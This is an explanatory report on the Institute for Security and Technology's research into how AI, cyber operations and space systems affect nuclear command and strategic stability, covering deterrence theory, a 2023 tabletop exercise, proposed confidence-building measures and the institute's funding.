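# The Institute for Security and Technology's research on strategic stability and emerging technology

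## What is IST, and what does it mean by strategic stability?

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is an American non-profit think tank from the San Francisco Bay Area that studies how new technology affects national and international security. Its work ranges from ransomware attacks on schools to the control of advanced AI models. Much of it concerns nuclear weapons, particularly whether AI, cyber operations and new space systems make a nuclear war between great powers more likely. In September 2026, IST gathered this nuclear work into the Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability, one of the three portfolios it now lists. "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear theory.

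### Deterrence and stability between two countries

Nuclear deterrence is the strategy of preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would face unacceptable consequences. Jeanloz and Stubbs (2018) write that during the Cold War this mostly meant threatening retaliation, and that for the superpowers the main function of nuclear weapons became preventing their use.

The threat works only if the victim has weapons left to retaliate with. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos whose positions the other knows. Each missile carries three warheads, and two warheads are enough to destroy a silo. Whichever country fires first can destroy all 100 of the other's missiles with 67 of its own, leaving itself with 33 and the other with none. Neither may want a war, but each knows that the other can make the same calculation, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first. Crisis stability,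 the absence of an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, is therefore very low.

Now suppose both countries move 40 of their missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find. A first strike can destroy at most 60 missiles, and the attacked country can retaliate with the remaining 40, which carry 120 warheads. Firing first no longer protects either country. A's leaders can wait, check a doubtful warning, or telephone B, because the hidden missiles give A a second-strike capability. The Atlantic Council's *OSCE and Strategic Stability* (2022) treats this capability as a foundation of strategic stability. Chyba (2020) applies the same reasoning to real weapons, arguing that putting several warheads on one missile threatens stability less when the missile is on an American submarine, because adversaries cannot find the submarine and so are not tempted to strike it first. Chyba adds that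 these warheads may still do some harm by making an adversary fear an overwhelming first strike.

Arms-race stability is the absence of an incentive to build more weapons. Suppose B develops interceptors that could shoot down 30 of A's 40 surviving missiles. B may see them as purely defensive, but they would leave A with only ten missiles for retaliation. A's obvious remedy is to put more missiles to sea, which B will notice. The two kinds of stability can conflict here, because A's build-up may restore its second strike, and so make the next crisis less dangerous, while also intensifying the arms race.

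A former Pentagon representative at the New START arms talks, quoted in the New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, combined both halves in one definition: "the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first" and the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. Chyba notes that every definition is contested, and that some cover any security environment in which states are not tempted to go to war. *Emerging Technologies and Strategic Stability* (2026), from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), uses a narrower definition that leaves out arms racing: rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict.

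IST uses "strategic stability" in both a broad and a narrow sense. Announcing the new Center, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) described its aim as a world in which emerging technologies strengthen "the conditions for stability and cooperation among states", which covers much more than the balance of nuclear forces. In its nuclear programme, IST stays closer to the classical meaning. It looks for ways to avoid crises while "preserving effective nuclear deterrence", so it takes the weapons as given and tries to reduce the risk of their use. The distinction matters because a technology can worsen relations between states without giving either one a reason to attack first.

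Real rivals in 2026 face a harder problem than A and B because there are three of them. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, counts the United States, Russia and China as nuclear peers. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, none is under negotiation. Perry World House blames this on Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry that China's nuclear build-up has left the US arsenal too small. An American force large enough to face Russia and China together will look excessive to each of them, which gives each a further reason to build more weapons. In July 2026 China tested a missile over the Pacific, its third such test after one in the 1980s and one in 2024. The United States is expanding its missile defences,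 and France plans a larger arsenal. In May 2026 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document.

### Nuclear command and the "always/never" requirement

A's forty missiles at sea deter B only if A can order them to fire. If B could destroy A's command posts, or jam or hack the links to its submarines, the submarines would survive but receive no launch order, and B would again have a reason to strike first. Much of IST's nuclear work therefore concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures that detect an attack, support a decision, and send or withhold launch orders. In the IST primer *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) compare NC3 to a nervous system and list the Pentagon's five functions for it: monitoring the situation,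 planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them day to day.

In an attack on the United States, satellites would detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of launch. Ground radars, at sites that include Alaska and Greenland, would then track the missile in mid-course. Harvey's paper for the Nautilus Institute describes the next steps as a conference between the president and senior advisers, an authenticated order to the forces (an "emergency action message"), and continued control over whatever forces survive. All of this has to happen very quickly. Cortino and Murphy recall that the first Soviet intercontinental missile, in 1957, could already reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes.

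They also explain that NC3 is so difficult to design because it must *always* let the forces carry out a launch the president has ordered, whatever the conditions, and *never* allow a launch or detonation by accident or without presidential authority. Engineers and officers call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. By Harvey's standard, the system must assure both even under the stress of a nuclear crisis.

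"Always" and "never" work against each other. In 1961 the US Air Force served "always" with the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a missile that would broadcast launch codes from above if all normal channels were lost. But every extra path for a genuine order could also carry a mistaken or forged one, and every extra lock that serves "never" might jam when the order is real. Similarly, an AI tool that speeds up warning may help a president act in time, but it may also deliver a false alarm faster.

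Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components in the American system, which was built piecemeal over decades and last significantly upgraded in the 1980s. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that most of these components support conventional as well as nuclear operations, which specialists call entanglement. An adversary who attacks a satellite to hinder a conventional campaign may therefore also blind the nuclear warning system, and the victim has to guess which effect was intended.

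Other countries have built very different systems. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's as vast and dating from the Cold War, like the American one, and China's as simpler and free of old hardware, which lets China adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political centers and have less infrastructure, so a single hit is more likely to disable the whole system. A measure that makes the American system safer may therefore not make Pakistan's safer.

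### From Technology for Global Security to the Perry-Shultz Center

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) began as Technology for Global Security. It gives 2017 as its founding year, but *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin*, its post of 30 July 2020 announcing the new name, put the start in 2016. The founders were national security professionals and Californian entrepreneurs who thought that technologists and policymakers were not talking to each other. One of them, Philip Reiner, is still chief executive. The World Economic Forum's *Philip Reiner* lists his earlier work at the Obama White House, the Pentagon and the defence contractor Raytheon.

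Before changing its name, the organisation asked its partners what they needed. They wanted trusted places to meet, experts other than the usual ones, and someone to follow ideas through. IST's evidence still reflects that answer, as it comes mostly from workshops, exercises and working groups. These methods are good at finding out what informed people fear, but much weaker at measuring how likely those fears are to come true.

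IST's nuclear programme grew out of its work on AI. In 2018, according to *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, IST began a joint project on the long-term opportunities and risks of AI for international security and warfare with the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The paper *AI and the Military: Forever Altering Strategic Stability* followed in February 2019.

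IST turned to NC3 in January 2019, when it held a two-day meeting of fifty specialists at the Hoover Institution with the Nautilus Institute, a research group on security and sustainability, and Stanford's Preventive Defense Project. The Nautilus Institute's synthesis report of that meeting, *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), which Reiner co-wrote, counted nine states with nuclear weapons and fourteen with NC3 systems, and found no common standards for how such systems should perform. In the same year, IST began designing CATALINK, a last-resort system for leaders to communicate with each other in a nuclear crisis.

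The US State Department's arms control bureau then supported an IST study of how states might limit the dangers of AI in nuclear command, published as *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023). The study proposed confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce mistrust, such as declarations and hotlines.

IST then expanded the programme with private money. In November 2024, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024) announced a project on AI in NC3 with Longview, a grantmaker with a fund for nuclear weapons policy. A workshop followed in April 2025. In December 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) described a second phase, funded by Longview, with an executive committee and four working groups.

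On 11 December 2025, the same day as that announcement, the Carnegie Corporation of New York made a 24-month grant for a programme to train 25 to 30 mid-career specialists a year, including through intensive courses in Silicon Valley. The Corporation's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* explains the grant by saying that most nuclear experts in universities and civil society lack the technical knowledge to judge how AI will affect deterrence.

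IST announced the Perry-Shultz Center on 10 September 2026, together with a separate Center for Advancing Cybersecurity. The name honours William Perry, US secretary of defense in the 1990s, and George Shultz, secretary of state in the 1980s. Perry said at the launch that "the technologies threatening stability, and those capable of preserving it, keep changing". The Perry-Shultz Center's president, Steven M. Kelly, served on the National Security Council staff and in the FBI before joining IST. The Center combines four existing lines of work: the project on AI in NC3, CATALINK, contacts with Chinese counterparts on the risks of the most advanced AI, and the Strategic Balancing Initiative.

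The last of these, the Strategic Balancing Initiative, has little to do with nuclear weapons. It aims to "accelerate American economic competitive advantage" over China by aligning the interests of investors and technology firms more closely with national security. During 2024 it brought together investors, companies and officials in quantum technology, biotechnology and energy. In all three fields, American investors had lost interest in hardware and other capital-intensive projects, according to IST's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The initiative's main report called for public support, including a framework for public capital and a programme to train founding teams. A second report, in October 2025, covered the gap between early-stage and late-stage finance.

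The Center's fourth project fits awkwardly with the other three. It exists to help one rival outpace the other, while the other projects depend on some cooperation between rivals, and CATALINK in particular needs China to accept it. The two aims can coexist, since the superpowers competed and negotiated at the same time throughout the Cold War, but officials in Beijing may find it harder to treat IST as a neutral go-between.

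### Who pays, and how independent is IST?

IST's income rose from $3.7 million in the 2024 financial year to $9.7 million in 2025, although the 2024 figure excludes a $1 million gift for that year's work that arrived in late 2023. IST's *2025 Annual Report* attributes $9.3 million of the 2025 total to non-government grants and about $200,000 to foreign governments. It lists no other government grants, a change from the time of the State Department study. Spending was $5.7 million, so some of the new money presumably pays for work in later years.

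IST's named donors for 2025 include foundations (Longview, the Hewlett Foundation, Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute), companies (Microsoft, Amazon's AWS, Meta, Mastercard) and the German and Swiss foreign ministries, which have backed CATALINK. Other donors chose to remain anonymous. The MacArthur Foundation funded the 2019 meeting on NC3, according to Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*. Funds for this kind of work are scarce, so an organisation in the field has reason to care what a few grantmakers find interesting. A consortium of nuclear funders that Longview helped to found gave out $5.4 million in its first round, against more than $68 million in proposals that it considered promising.

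Under its *Intellectual Independence Policy*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) keeps control of donor-funded work and accepts money only from donors who do not try to influence its research or recommendations. It does not lobby, and it publishes its audited accounts and tax return. The policy also commits IST, as a nonpartisan body, not to "adopt or advocate positions on particular matters". That is hard to reconcile with the 95 recommendations IST counted in its 2024 output, unless the positions belong to the authors alone, as in Cortino and Murphy's primer.

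These are IST's own assurances, though its published record contains no sign that a donor has changed a finding. The annual report names donors but not the amounts they gave, and some of them have a stake in the subject. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta build or sell AI, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns about its dangers. Where donors do influence an institute, they more often affect which questions it studies than what it concludes, and a policy on editorial control does not cover that choice of questions.

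## How could AI, cyber attacks and space systems make nuclear war more or less likely?

A president who is told that missiles are coming has a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. AI, cyber attacks and satellites can change what the president sees and how much anyone trusts it. They can also change which side would gain from striking first.

The Institute for Security and Technology's 2023 report on AI in nuclear command describes four uses: detecting signals of an attack, supporting decisions, identifying targets, and carrying orders to the forces. Saltini and colleagues cover the first three in more technical detail, calling them strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting. Governments keep much of this secret, so the researchers worked from open documents and inferred what some of the subsystems do.

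### What AI could add to nuclear command, and how it could fail

Nuclear forces have used automation for decades. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the AI now in these systems as "narrow". A typical example is a rule-based program that recognises a missile launch from sensor readings and passes the result to an officer to check. Military planners have preferred programs that always give the same output for the same input. "Novel" AI means more general systems that can plan and carry out long tasks, alone or as teams of software agents. Engineers can test a fixed set of rules fairly thoroughly, but a system that makes its own plans may do something no test covered.

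It is unclear how much novel AI has already entered nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration has begun, and cite OpenAI's agreement with the three US nuclear weapons laboratories and Anthropic's classified tests with the agency that oversees them. This evidence is weak because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning network. The Pathfinder program is a better example. According to Mishra and Reiner, it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Operators used to see these data in separate systems.

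Signal-detection software already compares sensor readings with the heat and flight path of a missile, and raises an alert when they cross a preset threshold. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to do this faster, to distinguish warheads from decoys and to filter out false alarms. It could also learn a rival's normal routine and flag departures from it. But a model may fail on anything unlike its training data, and no country has recorded a real nuclear missile attack from which a model could learn. An enemy might also corrupt the data (data poisoning). According to the 2023 report, the major danger is that analysts and leaders often see only the model's output, so they cannot tell which data produced it or whether someone has tampered with the data.

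Decision support is also partly automated. Computers work out where and when each incoming weapon will land, track the readiness of the forces and compose the coded launch message once a human has decided. AI would add recommended courses of action and simulate what might follow. Richer advice could be useful. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, wants leaders to have more than the Cold War's "multiple choice test" of major attack options. AI could also give the president more time to think by finishing the calculations sooner. But experts at IST's workshops for the 2023 study worried that AI could shorten the time for a decision. That could happen if commanders came to expect an answer as fast as the machine's, or if the other side sped up too. A well-worded recommendation may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than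 its accuracy warrants.

Adaptive targeting means re-ranking targets as new intelligence arrives. Traditional planning relied on fixed flight profiles and prepared strike options, whereas AI could compare alternatives continuously, taking account of weather and likely civilian casualties, and leave officers to approve the changes. AI could rank targets wrongly, but in targeting it may be most dangerous when it works well, because a country whose hidden missiles become visible loses its second-strike capability. Mishra and Reiner list monitoring mobile missile launchers and nuclear submarines among the uses of computer vision. Satellites can photograph submarines in port but not on patrol deep underwater, so missiles moved by road are more exposed.

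AI could most plainly help with implementation. Saltini and colleagues suggest that it could find working routes for messages faster than any human operator when an enemy is jamming or destroying the usual ones. This supports the "always" half of the always/never requirement. It may also make a crisis calmer, since leaders who are sure their orders will get through after an attack have less need to launch before one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on its NC3 primer likewise says that reliable command in general reduces dependence on hair-trigger alerts. But like any extra path for launch orders, it weakens the "never" half.

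### When two alarms are worth little more than one

The United States treats an attack as confirmed only when two independent kinds of sensor report it, a practice called dual phenomenology. An example with invented numbers shows why this works and how AI could undermine it.

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. A satellite network and a radar network each detect 99.9% of attacks, and each gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over ten billion days, the satellites would detect 9,990 of 10,000 real attacks but also give a million false alarms. An attack warning from the satellites alone would therefore have only about a 1% chance of being real.

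The system could also require the radars to agree. If the two networks make mistakes independently, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, or 100 times in all. Both will detect 9,980 of the real attacks, so a double alarm is right about 99% of the time.

That result assumes that the satellites' and radars' false alarms are independent. If half of the satellites' false alarms coincided with a false alarm from the radars because the same fault affected both, there would be 500,000 false double alarms against the same 9,980 real ones. The chance that a double alarm signals a real attack would then fall to about 2%. Much weaker links between the two systems' false alarms would also lower that chance.

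| Alarm (invented numbers) | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 9,990 | 1,000,000 | about 1% |
| Both, errors independent | 9,980 | 100 | about 99% |
| Both, 1% of errors coincide | 9,980 | 10,000 | about 50% |
| Both, 50% of errors coincide | 9,980 | 500,000 | about 2% |

Data fusion can create such a link. If one AI model cleans and classifies the readings from both networks, a flaw in the model or poisoned training data may make both appear to report an attack. An officer would then see a single error as two confirmations. Readings from 300 sensors are not independent either if one model processes them all. Fusion can still reduce false alarms overall, and nothing in IST's primers suggests that the United States has given up its two-sensor rule. But the rule protects a president only if the data from each kind of sensor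 are assessed separately before they are combined.

The starting estimate also matters. If a grave crisis leads the president to put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand, a single satellite alarm raises it to about 91%, even though the satellites are no more reliable than before.

### From a cyber attack to a nuclear decision

A cyber attack on a command network could lead to nuclear war. If leaders discover, or merely suspect, that someone has broken into the network or fed it false data, they can no longer be sure that its warnings are true or that their orders will arrive. The 2023 report argues that this loss of confidence could strengthen the "use-them-or-lose-them" instinct of nuclear commanders, who may prefer to fire while they still can. Cortino and Murphy add that the victim might mistake a minor intrusion for the start of a larger attack, and might blame the wrong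 country.

Cutting a network off from the internet does not fully protect it. The 2023 report cites Stuxnet, malicious software that compromised Iranian nuclear centrifuges even though their network was cut off in this way. It also cites the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020 as a warning about attacks through contractors. The report notes that many older American systems are analog, so replacing them with software will introduce weaknesses the old equipment did not have.

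A country might deliberately attack a rival's nuclear command. Jones (2019) writes in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that disabling an enemy's nuclear forces could avoid or limit the damage from an imminent strike, but could also "trigger unexpected actions" from those forces. Even the possibility of such an attack is destabilising, because a country that fears one has a reason to act first.

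Still, each step in this chain may fail to lead to the next. Leaders who doubt their warning system may decide to wait, particularly if they have submarines at sea. The 2023 report acknowledges that earlier research had mostly theorised that attacks on nuclear command would cause escalation, without establishing how strong the effect was. Stuxnet and SolarWinds show that intruders can get into guarded networks, but neither shows how a government would respond to an intrusion during a nuclear crisis.

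### Satellites that serve two kinds of war

IST has published much less on space than on AI. None of the sixteen items it filed under NC3 on its website between October 2023 and February 2026 was mainly about space systems. It discusses the nuclear risks involving those systems mostly in passages of broader studies.

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled because they share many satellites. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of its 2019 workshop, each side in a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia might attack the other's command and intelligence systems. A country that lost one of these shared satellites could see the attack as the prelude to a nuclear strike.

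Losing the satellites would also weaken the two-sensor rule. The United States would have to either wait for a second kind of sensor to confirm a radar warning or act on the radars alone. In the invented example, acting on the radars alone would mean relying on an alarm that is right 1% of the time.

The present American infrared warning system has relatively few satellites. Cortino and Murphy list six, with four successors planned and two more to watch the polar region. The manufacturer had delayed the first of the new launches to 2026, and the polar satellites are due to launch in 2028. Larsen's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) describes several overlapping sets of ground radars that can also identify an attack, so losing a satellite would not entirely remove the country's ability to detect one.

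Satellites also make war less likely, because they give leaders more time and can help expose a false alarm by showing that no missiles have been launched. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, argues that every nuclear power therefore benefits when its rivals' warning systems work well. He reports that Russia and the United States had kept their agreement not to interfere with each other's warning systems, and he wanted all countries with such systems to make a similar commitment.

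### Why the effects differ between the United States, Russia and China

The country studies that IST published with the Nautilus Institute in 2019 show that the same technology could have quite different effects in different command systems. The studies are now seven years old, and the one on China in particular describes a force that has since changed.

The American system grew piecemeal, so its warning and communications networks, according to Larsen, often worked independently of one another. This has an unplanned benefit, because networks that share little equipment are less likely to share a fault. Modernisation that joins them will give commanders better information, but may remove some of the independence that the two-sensor rule relies on.

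Russia has gone further in automating its warnings. Ryabikhin explains that the designers of its satellite warning system first planned a visual channel that would let operators judge the situation themselves, but later removed it. They argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be swayed by emotion. The system raises its threat level automatically, and an operator can then use a separate channel to argue that a warning is mistaken. Better sensors would help Russia a good deal, because at the end of 2014 it had three old warning satellites, one of which had reportedly malfunctioned while the other two gave coverage for only a few hours a day. It has since invested in replacements. But Russia's operators would still be a weaker check on a faulty algorithm than operators in a system that gives them a larger role.

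Ryabikhin also says that Russia's nuclear command is safe from cyber attack because it isn't connected to the internet, though he describes its early-warning system as "quite open" to one. Stuxnet is a reason to doubt that nuclear command is safe, because it infected computers that weren't connected to the internet either. The early-warning system's vulnerability is worrying because of how Russia might respond to an attack. In 2019 Ryabikhin was relieved that Russia had dropped a proposal to treat an attack on that system as a sign of coming nuclear attack. But IST's 2023 report described Russian doctrine as treating any attack on nuclear command as a possible justification for nuclear use.

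Russia's Perimeter system, which Western media call the "Dead Hand", is a backup intended to send launch orders even if a first strike has destroyed the normal chain of command. A reliable backup can make war less likely, because leaders who trust it don't have to launch on a doubtful warning. But if the system could act without a human, a false reading might start a war. Evidence about its use of AI is poor. Ryabikhin mentions "unconfirmed information" that AI software lies at its center, and says that most of what people know about the system is rumour. IST's 2023 report cites him but makes the stronger claim that Perimeter is "likely" to rely on such software.

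Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, found that China's leaders put strict control of their nuclear weapons ahead of the weapons' survival. In 2019, China kept its warheads in a central depot, apart from the missiles, and had ground radars but no warning satellites. A false alarm could hardly have caused an immediate launch, but it might have led China to put its missile force on alert, as its military texts call for after a warning. American satellites might then have seen China readying its missiles, and Washington might have thought China was preparing to attack.

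Better warning would make Chinese missiles harder to destroy by surprise, which strengthens crisis stability. It would also allow China to adopt launch on warning, firing before the enemy's weapons land, and so expose it to a kind of false alarm that its older practices had largely ruled out. For this reason, some Chinese strategists quoted by Cunningham doubted that such a change was wise. In 2019, she thought China was about a decade away from having the satellites it would need. In its 2023 report, IST expected AI to improve China's ability to launch on warning.

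Cunningham also found that China's nuclear and conventional command systems had grown more separate over time, partly because regional commanders could direct conventional missiles while only the top leadership could direct nuclear ones. This eases Western analysts' worry about entanglement, the risk that American strikes on China's conventional missiles would accidentally damage its nuclear command. The systems may still overlap at sea, where Chinese attack submarines and nuclear-armed submarines appeared to use the same radio stations. Submarines also make strict control harder, because an officer can carry an order by hand to a missile unit on land but not to a submarine on patrol. China's leaders may have to consider giving submarine crews some authority in advance.

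### Do these technologies stabilise or destabilise?

The Nautilus Institute's synthesis of the 2019 workshop called AI, cyber capabilities, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons "simultaneously promising and problematic". In *War on the Rocks* in November 2019, Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener of IST argued for the potential benefits of AI in nuclear command and asked for a more nuanced debate about it. IST's 2023 report, which both helped write, cites that article for the view that the United States would use AI to process and present information better, and would leave the decision to people.

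This is a reasonable defence against a machine launching missiles by itself. It is weaker against the false-alarm problem, in which a human makes the decision but relies on two warnings that share a fault.

Researchers outside IST also dispute the gloomier view. Steve Fetter and Jaganath Sankaran find that emerging technologies can either strengthen or weaken strategic stability, and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, considers the alarm about them often exaggerated. They have a point, since many of the benefits and dangers come from the same tools. Software can make a second strike more certain by keeping messages flowing to submarines, or less certain by finding mobile missiles. A country may well acquire both kinds, so whether "AI" stabilises deterrence is too broad a question to answer usefully.

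Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI center, has warned about AI outside the nuclear command system, a danger that IST's four uses only partly cover. Intelligence agencies and conventional forces are likely to adopt AI sooner and under looser rules than nuclear commanders, and their reports shape what a president believes before any warning sensor detects an attack. In the invented example, an intelligence model that wrongly indicated a rival was preparing for war could raise the president's estimate of the chance of an attack from one in a million to one in a thousand. A single false alarm would then make an attack seem nearly certain. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would not prevent this kind of error.

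## What did IST's exercises and workshops find, and what limits on AI did it propose?

IST's closest look at how officials might use AI in a nuclear crisis is a study it published in February 2023 for the US State Department's arms control bureau. The researchers held roundtables, two workshops and a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion in which participants play decision-makers in an invented scenario. Those taking part included senior people from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, along with AI researchers, many of whom worked on safety. The report does not include their names because they spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed to them.

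### A crisis among four invented countries

In the exercise, called BOUNDAR(ies), players advised a country's leader on national security during a crisis involving four fictional states. Each round gave AI a larger role. Players first considered whether to add AI to their nuclear command at all, and then how to respond to a rival that was matching or overtaking them. In the second round, software combined the separate AI outputs into one stream of data, which fed a program that advised leaders. An enemy attacked that program. The last round added targeting, so an error in the original data could affect advice about what to strike.

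Players trusted human sources more than machines. Some argued that leaders have learned how far to doubt a report from a human source but not one from an algorithm. Several others replied that people probably overrate human sources too. Players were still willing to leave the systems on during the crisis, partly to collect better figures on their accuracy, though some would test the systems but not use them.

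That compromise may be hard to keep to, because an adviser who has seen a prediction of an attack cannot easily ignore it. One technical expert suggested a more practical distinction. When a program reports that a rival is moving its missiles out of their bases, staff can treat the report as a hypothesis and look for satellite photographs that might confirm or refute it. But if they already suspect an attack and use the program to check, they may take its answer as proof. The technical participants generally thought the first use easier to defend.

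Engineers and policymakers also misunderstood each other. AI researchers use "explainability" to mean technical methods that show how a model reached its output, but policymakers often meant that an expert could describe the model's reasoning to them. An official told that a system is "explainable" might therefore expect a clear account of a warning, when the engineer has promised only a partial analysis of the model. Engineers also asked whether the fictional systems were realistic, while policymakers could not tell which were and distrusted those they found hard to understand.

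In the targeting round, players mostly accepted CasX, an algorithm for reducing casualties, but disagreed sharply about DialY, which estimated the risk of escalation. A likely reason is that analysts can estimate casualties by measuring things like where people live and how large an explosion would be, but estimating escalation means predicting what a foreign leader will think, and there is almost no data on how leaders behave in a nuclear war. Some players thought DialY would suit conventional operations better, or would be useful if it suggested ways to reduce the risk.

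Data poisoning worried players most when leaders relied on a single system fed by combined data. The players feared that leaders who doubted the system might reject its correct outputs and accept its wrong ones. Some players proposed going back to the last dataset they trusted, though others asked whether that was technically possible.

They also worried that rivals would skip testing in the rush to deploy. Sharing test methods could make a rival's warning system less likely to raise a false alarm, which would benefit everyone. But it could also help the rival build better weapons.

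### How far the results can be trusted

The exercise was useful for finding problems, but it can't show how common or serious they are. IST's report doesn't give the number of players. It refers readers to an appendix for the full design, but the appendix contains only proposed policy measures.

The finding about trust is the hardest to interpret because there was no control group. IST could have given two groups the same warning with the same record of accuracy, telling one that an analyst had written it and the other that a program had. Any consistent difference in their decisions would have been the trust gap. In BOUNDAR(ies), players complained that they lacked full accuracy statistics for the AI systems, and a sensible adviser would discount any source with an unknown error rate, human or machine. IST says the size of the gap needs more study.

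The result also seems to conflict with the usual worry about automation bias, but both could be true. Experts at an exercise about the risks of AI have good reason to be critical, whereas a tired duty officer who has seen a program give the right answer many times may stop checking it. The exercise tested only the experts, and IST thought that decision-makers without technical training would probably have produced very different results.

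The study's findings may also be dated, because it considered machine learning that was available or nearly available by early 2023, before AI agents could carry out long tasks by themselves. IST suggested that officials might become less distrustful of AI as they grew more familiar with it. If so, the gap the study's players showed may since have narrowed or even reversed.

### Confidence-building measures instead of a treaty

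IST saw little chance of a full arms control treaty on AI in nuclear systems. Existing agreements were already failing, and IST cited the collapse of the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Governments were also unsure how useful AI would be to them, and a state is unlikely to give up a technology before it knows that. It was also unclear whether a treaty should restrict the technology or particular uses of it.

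Verification is another obstacle, because inspectors can count missile silos from space but cannot see what software a command post is running. IST thought computing power was probably the easiest part of AI to verify. But it was sceptical of proposals for a computing agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, since some states accept that agency's inspections only voluntarily and others remain outside the nuclear non-proliferation system.

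The study instead proposed four groups of confidence-building measures (CBMs), each with options ranging from a statement by one official to an international agreement.

| Group of measures | A modest step | An ambitious step |
|---|---|---|
| Renouncing or limiting uses | An official rules out an AI "dead hand" | Nuclear states sign a joint agreement |
| Shared standards | One country adopts its own testing rules | Several countries agree on rules and allow inspections |
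| Education and exchange | A department briefs its staff on AI | Officials and researchers from several countries meet regularly |
| Better communication | An ambassador messages a counterpart about an incident | Leaders speak over a multilateral hotline |

The measures that are easiest to adopt would reassure a rival least. An official can quickly rule out an AI "dead hand", but a rival has no way to check the promise. Inspections would be much more convincing, but they would face most of the obstacles that made IST doubt a treaty. Some options would also burden one country more than others. For example, a limit on uncrewed nuclear delivery systems would affect Poseidon, the nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia says it is producing.

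Other measures need less trust. States could agree not to poison data that safety depends on, and each could require a human to brief leaders on certain AI outputs. IST has begun some of the education itself through its Carnegie-funded training programme. After the first group spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area, Murphy argued in *Two Black Boxes* for more shared knowledge between AI developers and nuclear policymakers. That may help American officials ask better questions, but it will not reassure Moscow or Beijing unless their officials take part in something similar.

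### A moratorium or a safety review?

Some researchers want a firmer limit. In 2023 Alice Saltini, who later co-wrote IST's primer on nuclear command, called for a moratorium on integrating AI into nuclear decision-making. The argument for a pause is that it could keep states from depending on systems they cannot yet test. A tool is harder to remove once officers have trained with it and the old equipment is gone.

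A moratorium would have to define which AI it covered, since nuclear forces have used simple automation for decades. It would also be as hard to verify as a treaty, and it could delay useful tools, such as software that gets messages through when an enemy jams the usual channels. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. If they are right, a pause limited to systems that advise on launch decisions would make more sense than a general ban.

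The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which Isabelle Williams wrote in September 2026, proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out "fail-safe reviews". These are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams argues that past reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgment remains central. AI may undermine all three assumptions, so reviewers would also have to examine its use in intelligence, cyber operations and other activities that shape what a leader believes.

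A government can start such a review without waiting for a rival, which makes it more practical than a moratorium. It would also cover problems that a promise of human control leaves out. But the results would probably be secret, so a review might make one country's arsenal safer without reassuring anyone else. A government could combine a review with CBMs by announcing that it had carried one out and describing its methods, while keeping any weaknesses it found secret.

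### The 2025 workshop and the working groups

IST returned to the subject in April 2025 with a workshop for policy, military and technology specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology drew three conclusions from it:

- Strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions.
- Officials and engineers urgently need war games designed for AI in NC3, so that they can test decision-support tools under pressure.
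- No existing framework credibly covers the certification and verification of AI in military systems, let alone in nuclear command.

The first and third largely repeat concerns from 2023, so the workshop was more a sign that those concerns had persisted than a source of new evidence. The call for war games is more useful because it addresses the main weakness of the earlier study. Games that compared the decisions of teams using AI with those of teams without it could show whether a tool makes a crisis more dangerous.

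The second phase of the project has an executive committee and four working groups. IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) lists eight committee members, including Bob Kehler, a retired Air Force general, Colin Kahl of Stanford, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The working groups study competition between states, views from different countries, technical development, and norms and governance. The committee first met online in November 2025, then for a day in San Francisco in April 2026. In May, 83 people took part in a meeting in Washington.

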